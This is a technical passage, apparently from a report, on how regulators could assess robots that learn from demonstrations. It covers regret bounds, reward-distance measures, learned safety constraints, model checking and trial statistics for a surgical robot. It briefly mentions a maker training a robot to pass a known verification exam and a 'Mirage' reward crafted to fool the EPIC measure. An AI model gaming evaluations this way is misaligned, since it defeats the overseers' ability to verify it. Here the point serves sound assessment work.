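They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in four simulations: a grid, a road, a lunar lander, and a robot avoiding a pit of lava. In the grid and the road, the rule's accuracy, measured by its F1 score, was close to the maximum of 1.00. The F1 score falls when the robot stops too early or fails to stop once its policy is good enough. A rival rule, which stopped only once the robot reproduced every action in a held-out set, was about as accurate but needed more demonstrations. Another rival, which stopped when the policy had not changed for a while, was clearly less accurate. A policy can stop changing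 only because the last few demonstrations all showed the same thing, as with the nurses' light patients.

In the grid and the road, each demonstration was one action in one situation, which is smaller than a demonstration in the older formulas. The robot typically needed demonstrations for about two thirds of all situations. No hospital could provide them for two thirds of the situations a lifting robot might meet. In the lander and lava simulations, where each demonstration was a complete run, about six were enough.

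Trinh and colleagues also mixed in suboptimal demonstrations. The robot's judgement of whether it had seen enough stayed above 95% accurate until more than about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of false positives, where the robot stops too early, stayed below 5% only until about 20% were suboptimal. A regulator should care more about false positives, because stopping too late only wastes the nurses' time.

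Eleven people recruited on a university campus then taught the robot through a web page, using the grid and the road with a threshold of 0.3. With the new rule, the robot stopped after seeing 22% of the situations in the grid and 25% on the road, compared with 45% to 69% under the rival rules. That is more than 60% fewer than in the simulations, perhaps because people choose informative examples when teaching. Of their demonstrations, 14% in the grid and 8% on the road were suboptimal, even though the users had written the road's reward function themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the policies learned under the new rule 4.31 and 4.15, higher than for either rival, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study shows that ordinary people can use the rule on small problems, but it did not include physical robots or professional experts.

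Using a random policy as the baseline is a serious weakness for safety. If w is 1.5, a heavy patient's slow lift scores −9 and the fast one −13. If a robot moving its arms at random would score −109, the gap between best and random is 100 points, and the fast lift has a normalised regret of only 0.04. It would pass the strictest threshold that Trinh and colleagues tested. They also offer a version that measures improvement over an existing policy, which would suit a hospital better because the realistic alternative to the robot is a nurse with a hoist.

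A robot can also choose which demonstrations to request. When it asked about the situation with the highest value at risk, it needed about 13% fewer situations. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that this strategy can direct the expert to the wrong place, because a large loss from one starting point may come from a decision much later in the task. Their method requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about where the robot is making costly mistakes. It is the first method with a proven limit on the number of requests when the expert makes mistakes.

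That limit is even looser than the 2004 and 2008 ones. The formula gives about 1.5 trillion requests for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, an expert with β = 4, a discount of 0.9, and a 90% chance of regret below 0.1. In experiments on grids of that size, a variant of the method reached this standard within 50 requests. Bajgar and colleagues tested the method only on grids, and assume the developer knows β.

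### What an assessor would have to accept

The small numbers of demonstrations depend on the assumptions that the list of features is complete, the prior is reasonable, and the setting for the expert's reliability is about right, so an assessor who accepts the bound is also accepting these assumptions.

The list of features is the most worrying, because the calculation can't detect a missing one. Suppose the developer records lifting time and pressure but not how much the sheet drags on the patient's skin. None of the sampled reward functions will penalise dragging, so the bound could fall to zero while the robot tears the skin of every frail patient. Syed and Schapire's analysis includes a term for rewards that the features don't capture, but somebody still has to estimate how much the list leaves out. At a discount factor of 0.95, an omission worth 0.01 points per moment adds 0.4 to the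 error they can guarantee.

The demonstrator may also neglect a feature on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard methods treat every demonstration as equally informative about every feature. A nurse concentrating on the patient's back may pay no attention to the heels, and the robot would then conclude that heels don't matter. The paper proposes finding the neglected features, asking for new demonstrations that attend to them, and treating demonstrations as less reliable about features the demonstrator wasn't watching.

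The prior matters most when there are few demonstrations. Which prior counts as uniform depends on how the developer writes the problem down. In the lifting example, a developer unsure of the order of magnitude of w might instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of w, with w ranging from 0.01 to 2. The recordings of light patients fit both priors equally well. For a heavy patient, the average loss of the fast lift would fall from 2.25 to 0.61 and that of the slow lift would rise from 0.25 to 1.11, so the fast lift would look better on average. The slow lift would still have the lower 95% value at risk, at 1.9 against 4.1. This supports using value at risk, but a more extreme prior would reverse that ranking too. Brown and Niekum used only the uniform prior and left the effect of others to future work.

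The reliability setting β can do the most damage, because a developer who overrates the experts gets a bound that is too low. Brown and Niekum tested this with a simulated expert that took a random action 20% of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate. With β at 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations, the bounds often underestimated the true loss because the method treated the expert's random actions as deliberate choices.

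In the lifting example, one recording is enough to produce a badly wrong bound. The developer starts with w equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, then adds a recording of a nurse lifting a heavy patient fast. With β at 10, the developer concludes that w is almost certainly below 0.5, and the 95% value at risk of the fast lift drops to zero. With β at 0.5, the value at risk is 4.3. If the nurse was in a hurry and the true w is 1.5, the fast lift loses 4 points, which exceeds the first bound but not the second. A nurse with β at 0.5 would lift this patient fast about one time in eight, so a recording like this would not be especially rare.

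*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied β with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and found it better to underestimate the expert's reliability slightly than to overestimate it. In the model used by *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong β, within limits, only multiplies the whole reward function by a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. A wrong β still affects Brown and Niekum's bound, because they fix the scale of the weights, so a change of scale can't absorb the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* also finds that when experts are mistaken about the objective itself, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

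A maker could try to measure the experts' reliability instead of assuming it. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before the demonstrations, to estimate how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. For example, nurses could perform a practice task with a known score. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards directly from imperfect behaviour, so it assumes that the training examples resemble the experts instead of assuming how reliable the experts are. Both approaches still need an assumption, but an assessor can at least check a measured β against the data. The assessor could also ask the maker to recalculate the bound for several priors and several lower values of β, and require the worst result to pass.

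### Average regret and rare injuries

Even a correct bound on regret is of very little use for detecting rare injuries, because regret is an average over all the lifts the robot might do. Suppose a policy injures one patient in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect. With the weights scaled as in Brown and Niekum's experiments, a single bad moment can lower the score by at most one point, so the injury adds at most 0.0001 to the average regret. If it lasted for the rest of the task, it could add ten times as much, or 0.001. Their tightest 95% bound, after nine demonstrations, was 0.13, which is still more than a hundred times larger. A policy that injured one patient in 10,000 could therefore easily have the same bound as one that injured nobody.

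The risk in "value at risk" is that the developer has misunderstood what the nurses want. The bound doesn't cover unlucky patients, because the method averages over good and bad lifts for each sampled reward function. Value at risk also ignores how large the losses are beyond the cut-off. If the policy were catastrophic under 3% of the plausible reward functions, the 95% figure wouldn't change. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, partly fixes this. For the heavy patient, it is 5.8 for the fast lift and 1.8 for the slow one.

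Brown and Niekum mention conditional value at risk as an alternative, and note that their framework works with any loss that depends only on the policy and the reward function. A maker could therefore calculate the loss in the worst one in a thousand lifts instead of the average lift. This would be much more useful to a regulator, but it requires a simulator that models rare falls accurately and a learned weight for falls that the nurses seldom or never demonstrated.

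Rare situations will appear in few demonstrations, if any. A problem that arises in 1% of lifts has a 78% chance of being absent from all 25 recordings. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses the fact that demonstrations can miss rare situations to prove a limit on what any learning method can achieve. It assumes a rare situation in which any of several responses could be the right one, and calculates the chance that no demonstration includes it, which would leave the learner to guess.

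*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows how many demonstrations it takes to see every situation the expert encounters. If there are S situations and the rarest arises in a fraction p of demonstrations, the chance of missing at least one of them in N demonstrations is at most S(1 − p)^N. For example, if there are 100 situations and the rarest arises once in a thousand lifts, about 7,600 lifts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing them all. If the rarest situation is half as common, the number roughly doubles. Even then, one recording of a dangerous moment reliably shows the right response only if the expert never makes mistakes. A low regret bound therefore can't establish an injury rate, which needs its own evidence, such as physical trials.

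### Priors that nobody wrote down

Developers can legitimately use prior knowledge to reduce the number of demonstrations. *Imitation learning with a value-based prior* (Schapire, 2007) describes a method in which the developer writes a rough model of the task and the learner treats it as an imperfect guide to the expert's behaviour. An assessor can read such a model and object to it.

A large pretrained robot model also brings prior knowledge to the task, but that knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), replacing a pretrained network of 2 billion parameters with one of 552 billion raised the success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks from 39.4% to 77.4%. Both networks were trained with the same five demonstrations per task and the same number of steps, so the whole improvement came from what the larger network brought to the task. The gap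 generally narrowed as the number of demonstrations rose to 50, as expected of a prior, which matters less as data accumulate.

In Cowling's tests on a physical arm, the pretrained model had also lost its lead by the time it was given a hundred demonstrations. For the largest model, changing which parameters were fine-tuned raised the success rate from 4% to 65%. A claim that 25 demonstrations are enough therefore applies only to one pretrained model and one training recipe. If the maker switches to a newer version of the base model, 25 may no longer be enough, even with the same recordings.

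More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily replace the prior with evidence. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, reports that extra demonstrations of the same scene and object stop helping after about fifty, while variety in scenes, objects and tasks continues to help. Developers also often remove the untidy examples. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), the researchers collected 100 demonstrations for each of three skills, discarded the episodes that failed a quality check, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on clean runs only, so the fine-tuning data contained no collisions or displaced objects. This suited their experiment, which tested how well a robot could recover from unfamiliar disturbances. But if a maker trained a lifting robot in the same way, its response to a slipping patient would be one that nobody at the hospital had chosen or demonstrated, and it would depend heavily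 on whatever the base model had learned from other robots and the web.

This makes it hard to calculate how likely such a robot is to fall short of what the nurses want by a given amount, because its developers have no explicit prior. But an assessor can calculate Brown and Niekum's bound for any policy, however it was produced. The assessor could use the nurses' recordings and an openly stated prior to infer a range of plausible reward functions, then measure the pretrained robot's loss under each in a simulator. The robot's own prior would remain hidden, but others could dispute the assessor's. The assessor would still have to defend the features, the prior and β, and would need a simulator good enough to show what the robot does with a heavy patient.

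## Can an inspector test or read the learned objective?

An inspector can test the learned objective if the robot has an explicit one and the inspector knows what the nurses want. In the lifting example, the inspector only has to ask which lift the robot would choose for a light patient and which for a heavy one. Suppose the nurses' weight on pressure, w, is 1.5, so they lift light patients fast and heavy patients slowly. Any robot with w between 0.5 and 2 does the same, so the inspector doesn't need to know its exact w.

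### A driving test for robots

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a general method. Its goal is a short set of questions, like a driving test, that works for any robot. The paper calls a robot exactly aligned if its policy is the best possible under the human's reward function, and approximately aligned if its regret is below a set limit from every starting situation. This limit is stricter than one on average regret, because good lifts of light patients can't make up for bad lifts of heavy ones.

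The method assumes that the human's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. It also assumes that the robot is "rational", meaning that it always picks an action that is best under its own reward function. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals to expect after action a in situation s, if the human's preferred policy takes over afterwards. Wherever a is a best action for the human and b is not, the robot's weights w′ should satisfy

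w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides, and Brown and colleagues prove that every rational robot with weights in that region is exactly aligned.

In the lifting example, let u be the weight on time and v the weight on pressure. Lifting light patients fast requires v < 2u, and lifting heavy patients slowly requires v > 0.5u. On a graph, the weights that satisfy both conditions form a wedge between the lines v = 2u and v = 0.5u. The all-zero reward function, which permits any behaviour, lies at the tip of the wedge. The strict inequalities exclude it, but it would pass if they allowed equality.

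Most of the inequalities are redundant. Suppose the hospital also has medium-weight patients, for whom a fast lift produces a pressure of 4. The nurses lift them slowly, which requires w above 1. A rational robot that lifts these patients correctly must also lift heavy patients correctly, so the inspector can drop the heavy-patient question. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the redundant questions automatically. In one simulated task, where a robot had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, two comparisons between routes were enough to check any rational robot.

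The quickest way for the inspector to get the information is to read the robot's weights. If there are k features, the inspector can also work out the weights by asking for the robot's scores in at most k well-chosen situations. Another option is to ask which of two recorded runs the robot prefers, as on the island. In tests on random grids, reading the weights and comparing runs both gave perfectly accurate verdicts.

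If the inspector can only watch what the robot does, no test can prove exact alignment. A robot that lifts one heavy patient in ten too fast will pass a single trial 90% of the time and ten in a row 35% of the time. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing which situations to test:

- The simplest rule picks situations where the best action is much better than the average one. It asked many redundant questions.
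- Another follows the demonstrations that would be most informative to a learner, and was almost perfectly accurate.
- The third picks only the situations behind the non-redundant inequalities. It needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

A short exam of behaviour is least useful for robots that only copy the nurses, which are the most common kind. The exam can be short because a rational robot's choice about one patient constrains what it will do with another. A copying robot's choices are not linked in this way, so it might lift medium patients slowly and heavy ones fast.

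The inspector also has to know the nurses' reward function, which they probably can't write down. For this case, Brown and colleagues build the exam from people's choices between pairs of runs. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best exams were 100% accurate, and one had only six questions, chosen from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons added little. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is far too low for certification, though this was only a first attempt. A regulator would also have to keep the questions secret, since a maker could train a robot to answer six known questions.

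Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to check alignment in every environment with the same situations and the same human reward function, however many situations there are. Amin and Singh found that inferring an unknown reward function takes more environments as the number of situations grows. The two-environment check works only if the inspector can build any environment, including physically impossible ones, and see the robot's entire policy in each. An inspector may be able to do this on a computer if the robot has an explicit reward function, but not on a ward.

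### Asking the robot for its reasons

In Mahmud and colleagues' method, the machine explains the score it gives a situation by listing how much each feature contributed. A person approves or rejects the explanation. If they reject it, the machine offers two alternatives from other reward functions it rates as plausible. The person picks the one closer to what they meant, and the machine updates its reward function.

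An explanation of how the learned objective scores a situation can reveal mistakes about situations that nobody recorded. If the explanation of a car's score for a person walking a dog shows that the dog contributes almost nothing, the inspector can guess that the car won't stop for a stray dog.

Some kinds of explanation narrow down the reward function more than others. One kind lists how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly. For a weighted sum, that list is the weights, so an expert who could state it correctly would remove all the ambiguity. A saliency map, another common kind, gives the size of each weight but not its sign, which leaves up to 1,024 possible reward functions if there are ten features. Most experts couldn't state the correct weights, but they could choose between two explanations. Each choice between random explanations halves the set of candidates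 on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of them.

The method did well in five small simulated tasks. Learning from ranked demonstrations alone gave almost perfect predictions on the training recordings but worse ones in new situations. Adding any kind of explanation helped, and listing the weights worked best in four of the five tasks. Saliency maps showed that dogs mattered, but not whether stopping for them was good or bad.

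For the lifting robot, an inspector could read w directly. A nurse might not know whether 1.5 is the right value, but would probably object to 0.1 after hearing what it means for a heavy patient. However, explanations can only mention features the robot has. If the reward function is a neural network, each explanation also applies to only one situation and may not hold in the next.

### Measuring the distance to a correct reward function

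With a correct reward function for comparison, an inspector could measure how far the learned one is from it. Subtracting one function's scores from the other's doesn't work, because rescaling a reward function changes its scores but not the robot's behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also points out that two reward functions can have almost identical scores, all close to zero, and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

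Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove the irrelevant differences first. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are randomly chosen situations and A is a randomly chosen action. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. Potential shaping changes these averages by the same amounts as it changes R, so it cancels. The inspector then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen range of situations and actions. The distance is

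√((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 if the functions differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

In the lifting example, suppose each lift is a single decision, and fast and slow lifts of light and heavy patients all have equal weight. If the nurses' w is 1.5, the distance is 0.05 for a robot with w = 1.9 and 0.88 for a robot with w = 0.1. But if the inspector includes only light patients, both distances are exactly zero.

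Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the policy that is best under the learned reward, even in an environment that behaves differently. But the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is at least 320 times the distance multiplied by the typical size of the rewards. It is looser still if the range of situations the inspector uses doesn't match what the robot will encounter.

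They tested the measure on a simulated object that had to move around a wall to reach a target. They measured each reward function's distance from the true one using random movements, expert movements and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each function and scored them under the true reward. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| How the reward function was made | Distance, random movements | Distance, expert movements | Distance, mixture | Score of new policies |
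|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from direct scores | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons of runs | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, situations only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, situations and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the measure | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The learning method trained a policy alongside each of the two reward functions it learned from demonstrations. Those policies did well, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the same reward functions failed badly. An inspector who watched the original policies would have had no reason to suspect the reward functions.

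Mirage matches the true reward function except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than at the target. On expert movements, its distance from the true reward function is almost zero, so an inspector who used only recordings of experts would have approved it. As Gleave and colleagues note, any method that treats the reward function as a black box can predict only what happens in the situations it covers.

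### What STARC adds

EPIC takes no account of how the environment behaves, so it can report a difference between two reward functions that no policy would notice. An example is the reshuffling of reward between a settled patient and a slip, which leaves the average unchanged. STARC, which stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes these differences too. One version replaces the reward for each action with the average over its outcomes s′ of

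R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V is the long-run return of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then rescales both reward functions to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also limits the loss from replacing any policy with one that the learned reward rates at least as highly, to a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. Because this limit applies to any policy, it covers robots whose training stopped early, which the EPIC guarantee does not. A large distance means that some replacement of this kind would cause a large loss. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better one.

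In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, and EPIC distances had a correlation of 0.78. The results were much worse for a simulated arm with continuous movements. Skalse and colleagues' sampling method estimated the distance between two equivalent reward functions at 0.9, although the true distance is zero, and the distance between two opposite functions at 1.7. The method ranked the two pairs correctly, but an inspector couldn't have used its estimates to set a sensible pass mark.

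Incomplete data also make EPIC less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages use scores from outside the reward function's training data, which may be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies recordings that contain only a few of the possible movements, for which the adjustment can leave some of the shaping in place.

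The bigger obstacle is that a regulator seldom has a correct reward function to compare the learned one with. If the hospital could write one down, the maker could give it to the robot and skip the demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest learning several reward functions by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. That can catch a mistake made by one method, but not a gap in the data, such as the missing heavy patients.

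These measures seem more useful for checking updates, where the inspector can compare a new reward function with the approved one. Small changes can add up, though. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so ten updates of 0.02 each could move the reward function up to 0.2 from the approved one.

### Learning limits instead of scores

A score lets the robot trade pressure against time, so a large enough time saving justifies any amount of pressure. Nurses may instead believe that pressure should never exceed a certain limit. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer such limits in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, using demonstrations from people who have different goals but obey the same rules, such as drivers who turn left or right at a junction but all keep a safe distance.

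Inferring an ordinary reward function provably can't always ensure that a machine follows a rule. Suppose a ward allows fast lifts at most half the time, and nurses prefer fast lifts. The best permitted policy is to choose between fast and slow lifts at random, with equal odds. A reward function can make fast and slow lifts equally good, but then always lifting fast, which breaks the rule, is also a best policy.

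The CoCoRL method starts from each demonstrator's average feature totals. Suppose one nurse's lifts average 4 seconds and 6 units of pressure, and another's average 8 seconds and 2 units. Both nurses stay within the ward's limits, whatever those are. If each limit applies to a weighted sum of the features, a robot that averages 6 seconds and 4 units must also stay within them, because it is halfway between two permitted points. The same is true of every other weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. These averages form the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. CoCoRL looks for the highest-reward policy whose average totals fall within the hull.

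This guarantee is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted or how many limits there are. The demonstrators can even be bad at the task, as long as they are safe. The guarantee is also very conservative. Lifts that average 8 seconds and 1 unit of pressure are gentler than either nurse's but fall outside the hull, because CoCoRL has no information that pressure is harmful. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe without further assumptions.

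The simple version of the guarantee assumes that the developer knows each demonstrator's averages exactly. If the developer has to estimate them, the number of recordings per demonstrator must exceed

d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

for d features, n limits and k demonstrators, if the robot is to exceed no limit by more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With four features, two limits, ten demonstrators, a discount of 0.95, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is nearly 24,000 recordings from each demonstrator.

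CoCoRL did much better in simulation than the formula suggests. On ten-by-ten grids it always found safe policies, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. An idealised copying method was just as safe until the environment changed, but then it started to break the limits. At a simulated road junction, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns and then drove straight ahead safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When it couldn't find a permitted policy, it fell back on stopping before the junction, an option that a robot holding a patient in mid-air wouldn't have.

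CoCoRL assumes that the demonstrations are safe and that the developer knows the right features. Its limits apply to averages, so a robot could stay inside the hull and still crush one patient in a thousand.

### Limits that an inspector can read

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a method that produces limits as written rules. The method looks at one feature at a time, finds the ranges in which the demonstrations cluster, and repeats this within each range, which yields a set of boxes around everything the experts did. Leaving the boxes counts as a violation, and their boundaries translate directly into rules such as "the speed is above 47.47".

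The developer then trains a robot with these rules and deletes those it rarely breaks, on the theory that a rule the robot has little reason to break was probably not a real constraint. In a small navigation example, this reduced six rules to one. This is a sensible way to make the list readable, but it is dangerous for certification. The published examples used a cut-off of one violation per thousand checks, so the method could delete a rule that matters only in a rare emergency.

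Baert and colleagues applied the method to recordings of real traffic on German motorways. The resulting car both left the road and hit other vehicles less often than one with hand-written penalties for doing so. The rules include a minimum distance from other cars and from the edges of the road, and a speed range of 20.67 to 47.47 metres per second (about 74 to 171 km/h). The speed range reflects how people drove on the days of the recordings, so a car that slowed below 74 km/h in a traffic jam would break the rules.

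Another rule, which Baert and colleagues call debatable, pushes the car towards the left lane in certain gaps in traffic. This is odd for a rule learned in Germany, where drivers are supposed to keep right. An inspector can find this mistake by reading the rule and can ask the maker to delete it, which would be much harder with a neural network.

The rules have no proof of safety. Baert and colleagues build on the CoCoRL argument and claim that a union of boxes is convex, but in general it isn't, so the CoCoRL guarantee doesn't carry over. For example, two boxes that form an L leave out the points between the arms.

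The rules also didn't transfer well in simulated tests. A simple robot had a hazard cost of 27.9 under rules learned from its own kind and 41.0 under rules learned from a car-like robot doing the same task. Under rules learned from a different task, pushing a box, its hazard cost fell to 4.5, but its reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5.

### A learned limit depends on the machine

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect trouble with transfer. They prove that a constraint learned from safe demonstrations describes every situation from which the machine can no longer avoid a failure, such as hitting a tree. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube. People usually assume that the constraint describes only the failure itself.

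Suppose a robot arm moves towards a bed rail at half a metre per second. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 cm to stop. An expert who never hits the rail will never be closer than 12.5 cm at that speed, so nobody can tell from the recordings whether the rule is against hitting the rail or against getting too close to stop. The proof compares the expert with a learner that has no constraints and visits every situation at least some of the time. If the expert visits every situation it can escape from, only the inescapable ones are missing from the demonstrations, and a perfect classifier would mark exactly those as forbidden.

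The result held approximately in a simulation with a round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations. The learned constraint was visibly larger than the obstacle for a sluggish vehicle, but close to the obstacle itself for a nimble one, because a nimble vehicle could swerve at the last moment. Some errors remained where the demonstrations were sparse.

An arm with half the braking power needs 25 cm to stop, but it would inherit the 12.5 cm limit. Qadri and colleagues assume that the new machine plans ahead using an accurate model of its own movement. In that case, the inherited limit makes it too cautious at worst, or leaves it with no permitted way to do the task. But a simple monitor that brakes when the arm reaches the learned boundary would act too late. Transferring the limit to an arm with stronger brakes is safer, since an arm that can stop in 6 cm would only keep an unnecessary distance.

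In the running example, the nurses steer the robot's own arms, so the learned limits suit that robot. If the maker learned from nurses lifting patients by hand, the limits would reflect how fast a nurse can catch a slipping patient. Even with steered demonstrations, a new motor or gripper could make the limits wrong. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on several machines and forbidding only what every learned constraint forbids. The combined constraint should come closer to describing the failure itself, but they haven't tested this yet.

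### Checking a learned policy against a written rule

A hospital can also write the safety rule by hand and leave only the task to be learned. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, use a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic. A typical rule is

P≤0.2 [ true U≤64 unsafe ]

which means that the probability of reaching an unsafe situation within 64 steps must be at most 20%.

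The method adds a checking step to Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. A program called a model checker uses a model of the environment to calculate the probability that a policy leads to an unsafe run. If that probability exceeds the limit, a second program produces a counterexample, a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability is over the limit. The learner then looks for a policy that is close to the expert's and far from the counterexample. If the developer supplies one safe policy to start with, such as standing still, the method is guaranteed to return a policy that satisfies the rule, though in the worst case this is the policy it started with.

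In Zhou and Li's first example, an expert moving on an eight-by-eight grid, where one move in five goes in a random direction, had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe area. They gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations, all of which avoided that area. Ordinary apprenticeship learning identified the goal but not the danger, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering the unsafe area. The new method reduced this chance to 19.0% when the limit was set at 20%, and to 4.2% when the limit was 5%, which is much safer than the expert.

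They also tested it on a cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. The rule forbade the cart from being too far to one side while the pole leaned too far in the same direction.

| Limit on breaking the rule | Calculated probability | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 165 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

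The safest policy lets the pole fall immediately. In another task, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and with a limit of 20% it could not reach the top in time.

This approach suits certification better than the others because someone writes the rule before development begins. Its weak point is the model of the environment. Zhou and Li built the models for the cart and the car from sampled data, so the percentages apply to those models and may not hold for the real systems. Their largest grid had 4,096 situations, far fewer than a robot holding a patient would face. A hospital would also have to decide what counts as unsafe and how often to allow it, since neither can be determined from recordings of nurses.

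### What the inspector must be given

| Method | From the maker | From the hospital | Simulator or model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exam (Brown and colleagues) | The reward function, or the robot's answers to comparisons | The nurses' reward function, or many comparisons | Needed to write exact questions |
| Short exam, behaviour only | The robot's actions in chosen situations | The nurses' reward function | Needed to choose the situations |
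| Explanations (Mahmud and colleagues) | The reward function | People to judge the explanations | Not needed |
| EPIC (Gleave and colleagues) | The reward function | A correct reward function | Not needed, but the range of situations must be broad |
| STARC (Skalse and colleagues) | The reward function | A correct reward function | Needed, or samples from the real environment |
| Safe set (Lindner and colleagues) | The robot's average feature totals | Safe demonstrations and a complete list of features | Needed, unless physical trials can supply the averages |
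| Learned rules (Baert and colleagues) | The rules | People to read them | Needed to shorten the list |
| Written rule (Zhou and Li) | The policy | The rule and an acceptable probability | Needed, and must be accurate |

If a robot only copies its demonstrators, the maker has no reward function to give the inspector. The inspector can still run a behaviour-only exam, check whether the robot's averages fall inside the safe set, or check its policy against a written rule. The exam can't prove alignment, and the other two checks require either a good simulator or a great many trials. A regulator who wants to read the objective must say so before the maker chooses how the robot will learn.

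## How much can trials prove about a surgical robot taught by surgeons?

An inspector who has no learned objective to examine can watch the robot work instead. A few trials can show that a surgical robot is able to do an operation, but it takes hundreds or thousands to show that it rarely fails. The most impressive result so far, eight successes in eight attempts, is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in three.

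### Eight gallbladders

That result comes from *SRT-H* (2025), a Johns Hopkins University system that performs part of a gallbladder removal. The robot starts after a person has dissected the tissue around two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. It grips the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the other. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts, and eight returns to the starting position for a new clip or instrument.

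One neural network issues short instructions in English, and another turns them into movements. If something has gone wrong, the first network replaces its usual instruction with a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The researchers tested the system outside the body on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it finished all eight without human help. It corrected several of its own mistakes, including a clip applier that was about to close on both tubes at once and a gripper that missed the gallbladder. It also worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood.

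The training data consist of about 18,300 demonstrations, or 20 hours of recordings. In about 5,200 of them, the demonstrator deliberately put the instruments in a bad position and then showed how to recover. Experts make few mistakes, so ordinary recordings of their work contain few recoveries. The staged demonstrations partly fill this gap, but they cover only the mistakes that the researchers thought to stage.

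Hansen and colleagues used two research assistants with no clinical role, rather than surgeons, to give the demonstrations. A surgical resident had trained both assistants, and one of them provided 94% of the recordings, so the robot largely reproduces one person's habits. Describing the robot as "learned from surgeons" on a data sheet would mislead an assessor.

The 18,300 demonstrations also came from only 34 organs. The assistants repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that didn't lock and scissors that they didn't fully close, and made a real cut only on the last repetition. This was a clever way to get more data from each organ, but the number of organs is a better measure of how much anatomical variety the robot has encountered.

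### What eight successes can establish

If each operation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a surgical robot completes eight trial operations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 31%. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still get through eight without a failure about one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't rule out 31%. For larger trials without a failure, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of operations.

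| Operations, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
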